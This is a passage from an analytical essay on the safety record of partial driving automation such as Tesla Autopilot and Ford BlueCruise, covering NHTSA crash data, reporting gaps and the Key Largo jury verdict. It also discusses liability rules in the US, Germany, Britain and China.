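| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

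The hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 crashes (54 percent). As in Philadelphia, that gives a driver at about 70 mph nearly 3 seconds to start braking in time to stop. But in the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had met Autopilot's requirements for showing attention, as they were before the 2023 recall.

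Another 111 crashes fit the pattern of mode confusion. The driver seemed to have accidentally switched off the automatic steering by turning the wheel, while cruise control kept the car moving. Of the 55 crashes that investigators studied in detail, 43 happened within 5 seconds of the override.

The 211 frontal crashes included 13 fatal ones, with 14 deaths. NHTSA's closing summary also reports at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse of the system played an apparent role". The full review covered 29 fatal crashes, but they can't all be attributed to Autopilot, because NHTSA set 15 of them aside. The total of 49 injuries in the frontal crashes is probably too low, because it matches the count from the detailed cases alone, and the agency's table gives no injury count for the other 68.

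The review is good evidence that many of these drivers were not watching. But it cannot show whether Autopilot raised or lowered the number of crashes, because it leaves out every crash the system prevented. NHTSA also reported no similar analysis of Teslas driven by hand, whose drivers sometimes hit plainly visible objects too.

### Crashes that never reach the data

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems. They must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow.

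Carmakers can report only the crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. Its cars sent the company some driving data, but not whether an airbag had gone off. By December 2025, according to the NTSB, Ford had reported 35 incidents and Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85 percent of the total from all carmakers. Tesla learned of 83 percent of its cases from data that the cars sent automatically. The difference is therefore weak evidence of whose system is safer, and a carmaker that improves its crash detection will seem to have more crashes.

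Tesla also misses some crashes. NHTSA found some that the company's data link had not transmitted, and noted that Tesla largely receives data only when an airbag or similar device deploys. Airbags deploy in 18 percent of the crashes that American police record.

Even a known crash may leave poor evidence. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise computer did not record the crash, and the data sent to Ford stopped five and a half minutes earlier. In Philadelphia, the computer saved only the last 2 seconds. American rules do not require cars to record whether a Level 2 system was on, and in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to consider changing this. In March 2026, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require recordings of Level 2 systems. The European Union already requires new cars to record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems.

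The order does not require carmakers to report miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Dividing the billion hands-free miles that Dnistran reported for Ford by the company's 35 reports would give one crash every 29 million miles. That rate would be unreliable because the mileage total runs to autumn 2026, the reports stop in 2025, and Ford probably never heard about many of the crashes.

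Driverless cars are easier to assess because no human driver shares the work. Even so, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that researchers had to remove hundreds of redundant records from the federal data before making a realistic comparison.

### Does overreliance cancel the benefit?

Partial automation may prevent some crashes and cause about as many by encouraging drivers to look away. This would fit the lack of any clear benefit in the IIHS and HLDI studies, the longer glances that cameras have recorded and the drivers in NHTSA's review who never braked. The reliability paradox would help explain why better engineering alone does not solve the problem. The NTSB similarly questions whether Level 2 systems improve safety beyond what emergency braking achieves.

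However, a study may find no difference because owners used the systems too little for any effect to appear, so the finding does not show that two large effects cancelled out. The cars in those studies were also from model years 2013 to 2019, and their systems did much less than Full Self-Driving does now.

Alternatively, partial automation may make driving safer, but nobody has measured the benefit properly. Adaptive cruise control keeps longer gaps and tailgates less than people do. A study of Cadillac drivers found less hard braking with Super Cruise on than in manual driving under similar conditions. The braking result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a car that hits a stopped vehicle without slowing, as both Fords did, records no hard braking. The remaining twofold difference in Tesla's figures is the best evidence for a benefit, and only several unmeasured factors acting together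 could account for it without one.

Systems that work only on motorways are likely to have little effect on total crashes, whether they improve safety or worsen it. Cicchino estimates that only 6 percent of police-reported crashes in the United States are rear-end or unintentional lane-departure crashes on interstates. A perfect system that drivers used for half their interstate miles could prevent at most 3 percent of all crashes, and emergency braking would already have prevented some of those. Systems that also work on city streets could prevent or cause more crashes.

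A randomised trial could show whether partial automation makes driving safer. Ford gives buyers a three-month free trial of BlueCruise, and a carmaker could delay a free trial like this for a randomly chosen half of its buyers. The two groups would then have similar drivers, cars and roads. At the rate of major collisions for Teslas driven by hand on highways, each group would need to cover about a billion highway miles to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 25 percent reduction. That figure assumes the group with automation used it all the time. If they used it for only 40 percent of their miles, the average among Super Cruise users, each group would need about 7 billion. Tesla owners drove 11.4 billion highway miles by hand in ten months of 2025, so at least one company has a large enough fleet for such a study.

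## Who is responsible when supervision fails

Courts can't wait for a research trial of that size. When a car kills someone while its driver is responsible for supervising the automation, a prosecutor has to decide whether to charge the driver, and a civil jury may have to decide how much the company that designed the system should pay.

Carmakers usually argue that the driver is responsible, because the company told the driver to watch the road constantly and the driver agreed to this by switching the system on. They say the driver could have seen the hazard and braked in time, but was doing something else.

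This is a good argument for holding the driver responsible, but a weaker one for blaming the driver alone. That would require that the instruction was clear, that the driver understood the risk, and that an ordinary driver can supervise the car. Even if all three are true, another party can also be at fault for the same death.

### The crash at Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on, along an undivided two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was on the phone to an airline, trying to book a flight, when he dropped the phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing beside the Tahoe, and severely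 injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. In the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the evidence and decided what a jury should hear. Autopilot had a 45 mph limit on such a road, but McGee had overridden it by pressing the accelerator, which left the automatic steering on. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not sound an alarm or brake.

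About 66 seconds before the crash, a message on the screen warned McGee that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. Six years later, the two sides still disagreed about whether the override had also disabled automatic emergency braking, so a driver could hardly have been sure.

### Testing the argument on this driver

Each time McGee switched on the automatic steering, the car displayed a message instructing him to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Bloom described these messages as "more akin to instructions than warnings", because they did not mention the danger of ignoring them. The owner's manual warned against using the automatic steering on roads like this one. Bloom thought the manual's warnings appeared "accurate, clear, and unambiguous", but McGee had never read them, and a jury could find that Tesla had made them too hard to reach on the car's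 touchscreen.

Tesla's marketing had given a different impression. One video said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Elon Musk predicted that human intervention would make driving less safe by the following year at the latest. However, there was no evidence that McGee had seen the video, and he did not believe Musk's statements had influenced his purchase. The law firm Hanson Bridgett notes that the court also criticised the plaintiffs' lawyers for taking some of Musk's statements out of context. The marketing is therefore better evidence of what Tesla encouraged drivers to believe than of why McGee looked down.

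McGee only partly understood what he had agreed to. He knew that the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop at stop signs, and that he was responsible for driving safely. But he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would help him avoid crashes, and expected it to stop for a parked car. He had accepted a duty without understanding what would happen if he neglected it for a few seconds. Benavides and Angulo had not agreed to anything, so McGee's consent could not determine what Tesla owed them.

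He could have avoided the crash. By his own account, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, which a car at 62 mph covers in 11 seconds. Reaching for a phone is also a choice, unlike the gradual loss of attention that comes from watching automation for a long time. The case for blaming the driver is much weaker when a car drifts out of its lane within two seconds, or when a driver who has watched the road for an hour misses a rare hazard. A court that asks only whether an attentive driver could have braked will treat all these drivers alike.

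### Foreseeable misuse

A designer has to consider how people will use a product as well as how they are instructed to use it. Foreseeable misuse is use that goes against the instructions but that a designer could reasonably have predicted. Safety engineers generally try to remove a hazard through design, then to guard against it, and rely on warnings only for the remaining risk. A company that predicts misuse and adds only a warning is relying on the weakest of these remedies.

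Florida law includes a similar idea in two tests for product defects, neither of which requires a product to be foolproof. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the second, the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

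McGee's misuse was easy to foresee because his car had recorded it. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts", which switched Autopilot off for the rest of a drive after repeated warnings. He could cancel a strikeout by shifting into park and back into drive, and on average he had Autopilot running again in 2.5 minutes. On the day of the crash he had already received one strikeout and was one warning away from another. The records show that Tesla could have designed the car to respond differently, though they don't show that anyone at the company had noticed him.

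Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, argued that a one-week suspension after each strikeout would have prevented the crash, because McGee would either have been without Autopilot that day or have driven more carefully for fear of losing it. Tesla objected that earlier suspensions would have changed the timing of all the later ones, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been available. Bloom found the objection persuasive but left the question to the jury, noting that Tesla had since adopted its own suspension policy.

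A company isn't responsible for all the misuse it predicts, since every carmaker knows that some people use phones at the wheel. For it to be responsible, there also has to be a reasonable way to reduce the danger. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, objects that the plaintiffs wanted three features that were not standard in 2019: limits on where Autopilot would work, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. It warns that such braking could cause collisions by reacting to hazards that aren't there. That is a real drawback, as Ford's reasons for ignoring stationary objects also show. The objection is less convincing for the other two features, because General Motors had already put both into Super Cruise.

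### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, people blame the nearest human, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and its maker, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the operators at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station that had a partial meltdown in 1979, and the pilots of Air France flight 447.

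The idea applies well to silent failures. A Level 2 driver cannot inspect the software, does not know how often it fails and may get no warning, yet is the obvious person to blame because they are legally the driver. The idea applies less well to someone who has plenty of time and decides to do something else. McGee, unlike Benavides, had control in the last 11 seconds.

Defenders of driver responsibility can also point out that most owners behave better than McGee did. In Mueller's month-long study of Tesla drivers, 10 of the 14 were never locked out of Autopilot. If the same car has both careful and careless drivers, the difference must lie partly in the people. Drivers of ordinary cars also run the Key Largo stop sign, and Mary Cummings, an engineering professor who testified for the plaintiffs, conceded that she had no study showing that drivers using Autopilot reach for dropped objects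 more often than other drivers.

Drivers may take less care if they expect the carmaker to pay, but the effect is unlikely to be large. A driver who looks away still risks death, prison and a lawsuit, even if the carmaker has to pay for its own share of the fault. It seems at least as worrying that a company has less reason to improve a design that encourages drivers to look away if it can always blame them.

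### How the jury divided the blame

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Insurance Journal (2026) calls it the first verdict by a federal jury on a fatal crash involving Autopilot. The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

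Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla (2025) had earlier argued to Bloom that the US Constitution did not allow punitive damages to exceed that share. The appeal appears undecided as of early December 2026. The table shows how much money is at stake if the compensation does not change.

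| Outcome | Punitive damages | Tesla pays in total |
|---|---|---|
| The award stands | $200 million | $243 million |
| Limit of three times Tesla's share | $128 million | $170 million |
| Limit of one times Tesla's share | $43 million | $85 million |
| Judgment for Tesla | Nothing | Nothing |

The result also depended on who was suing. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that in most states, a driver whom a jury found 67 percent at fault would recover nothing. If a driver like McGee had hit a tree and died in one of those states, Tesla would probably have owed nothing, even with the same design and division of blame. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver, so the size of this verdict exaggerates the pressure that lawsuits put on the company.

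Other cases have ended differently. Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking, and settled with the family of the Mountain View driver just before trial. One jury's percentages of fault do not bind the next jury or measure how safe Autopilot was overall.

The carmaker also often controls the evidence plaintiffs need. Electrek reports that in October 2025 Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. A family that cannot afford such an expert may never find out what the car detected.

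### Criminal charges

A civil jury can assign a driver two-thirds of the blame, but a criminal court must find the driver guilty or not guilty. Prosecutors have so far concentrated on the person behind the wheel. In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in Gardena, California, and killed two people in another car. Its driver pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation in 2023. The operator in the Tempe crash pleaded guilty to endangerment the same year and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber.

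The driver in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash faces charges of homicide while driving under the influence. Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case had no trial date, and it still appears to be pending. The NTSB gave her failure to respond, while impaired and distracted, as the probable cause, so it would be hard to call her merely a scapegoat for the system. It also named Ford's failure to control speed as a contributing factor, but a design flaw does not excuse drunk driving.

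The Tempe case is closer to what Elish describes. The operator broke a clear rule, but Uber had chosen to have her work without a second employee or the Volvo's emergency braking. Only the operator got a criminal record. Punishing her may deter other operators from streaming television at work, but it could not correct Uber's decisions.

### Which rules encourage a better design

A driver can pay more attention to the road, but only the carmaker can change the driving system's alerts, speed limits or software. Liability rules therefore matter partly because they affect whether the carmaker will pay to improve the system.

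Suppose, using invented figures, that a better monitoring system costs $100 per car and prevents one death for every 50,000 cars, and that juries would value each death at $10 million. The system prevents $200 of harm per car, so it is worth installing. But a company that pays only a third of the damages would avoid only about $67 in damages per car, so it would lose money by installing the system. Punitive damages can make up the difference, but only if victims sue and win. The Chamber of Commerce warns, by contrast, that large and unpredictable awards will make companies abandon safety features. This could happen if juries punished companies for adding a helpful feature, but the Benavides plaintiffs objected to the lack of limits on a feature that Tesla was already selling.

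The table compares rules for supervised systems with rules for systems that let the driver look away.

| Rules | Who answers for the driving while the system is on | The carmaker's reason to fix the design |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 in the United States | The driver | Lawsuits over defects, and recalls |
| Level 3 in Germany | The car's keeper, and the driver if at fault | Claims from insurers over defects |
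| Self-driving under Britain's 2024 Act | The company behind the system | Fines, or loss of authorisation |
| Cars with a driver in Shenzhen, China | The driver, who may then claim against the carmaker | Claims over defects, and national approval |

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow drivers of Level 3 cars to turn their attention away from the road. They must stay ready to take over when the car prompts them to, or when it is obvious that the system can no longer work as intended. The keeper, usually the owner, is liable to victims regardless of fault, and the keeper's insurer normally pays, so victims get compensation without having to investigate the software. The driver can avoid liability by proving that they were not at fault. The carmaker pays only if the insurer can prove a defect, though an insurer is better able to do that than an injured pedestrian.

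Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates the two kinds of system more sharply. It allows the government to authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The person in the driving seat then becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. That person still has to insure the car, keep it roadworthy and take over after a valid request, and the immunity ends when the time allowed for the handover runs out. The 10-second minimum in the UN rule matters legally because a shorter handover would expose the driver to prosecution sooner.

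Under the British Act, a company, usually the carmaker or software developer, is responsible for each authorised system. Regulators can fine it, order it to make changes or withdraw the authorisation, and withholding safety information from them can be a crime. This gives the company a reason to fix faults before anyone sues. The Act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself without monitoring. This rule deals directly with confusion about who is driving, whereas California had to bring a false-advertising case over the names Tesla gave its systems.

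However, the Act gives no immunity to drivers of Level 2 cars, which are the cars people can buy. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

China relies more on approval before sale, and the power to refuse it gives regulators a strong influence on design. For the national Level 3 pilots, a carmaker has to apply together with a company that will operate the cars, which keeps early use away from ordinary owners. In April 2025 the industry ministry also told carmakers not to exaggerate what their systems could do. Under Shenzhen's 2022 regulations, if an automated car has a driver, the driver is responsible for a crash but can recover the money from the carmaker if a defect was to blame. This leaves the driver in a weak position, having to pay first and sue the carmaker later.

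### Three ways to design the driver's role

The NTSB and IIHS want Level 2 systems to keep the driver engaged through shared steering, stricter monitoring and limits on where and how fast the car will drive itself. Cummings argues against hands-free systems in particular and told the Associated Press, according to Newsday, that people who take their hands off the wheel "will likely take their minds off the driving task". Keeping drivers engaged makes it fairer to hold them responsible, because they are still doing part of the driving. It also makes the systems less comfortable to use, and the Volvo test-track experiment showed that a driver who looks engaged may still not act.

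Supporters of Level 3, including the regulators behind the UN rule and carmakers such as General Motors, would let drivers look away and give them a proper handover. Liang's research supports adapting the time allowed for the handover to the driver and the traffic. This arrangement is fair only if the company is responsible for the driving until the handover is complete, including any failure the system does not announce, because a driver who is allowed to read a book cannot also guard against such failures.

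Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, removed the driver as the fallback. When it was still Google's self-driving car project, it tested a supervised motorway system on employees and abandoned it after seeing how inattentive they were. Bainbridge's reasoning also supports removing the driver as the fallback for failures that unfold too quickly for a person to respond. Musk has compared the driver to a lift operator, whom nobody wants any more because automatic lifts are safer. The comparison works for a car that can handle its own failures. Tesla's supervised cars still need a driver to do this, as McGee's did at the end of Card Sound Road.
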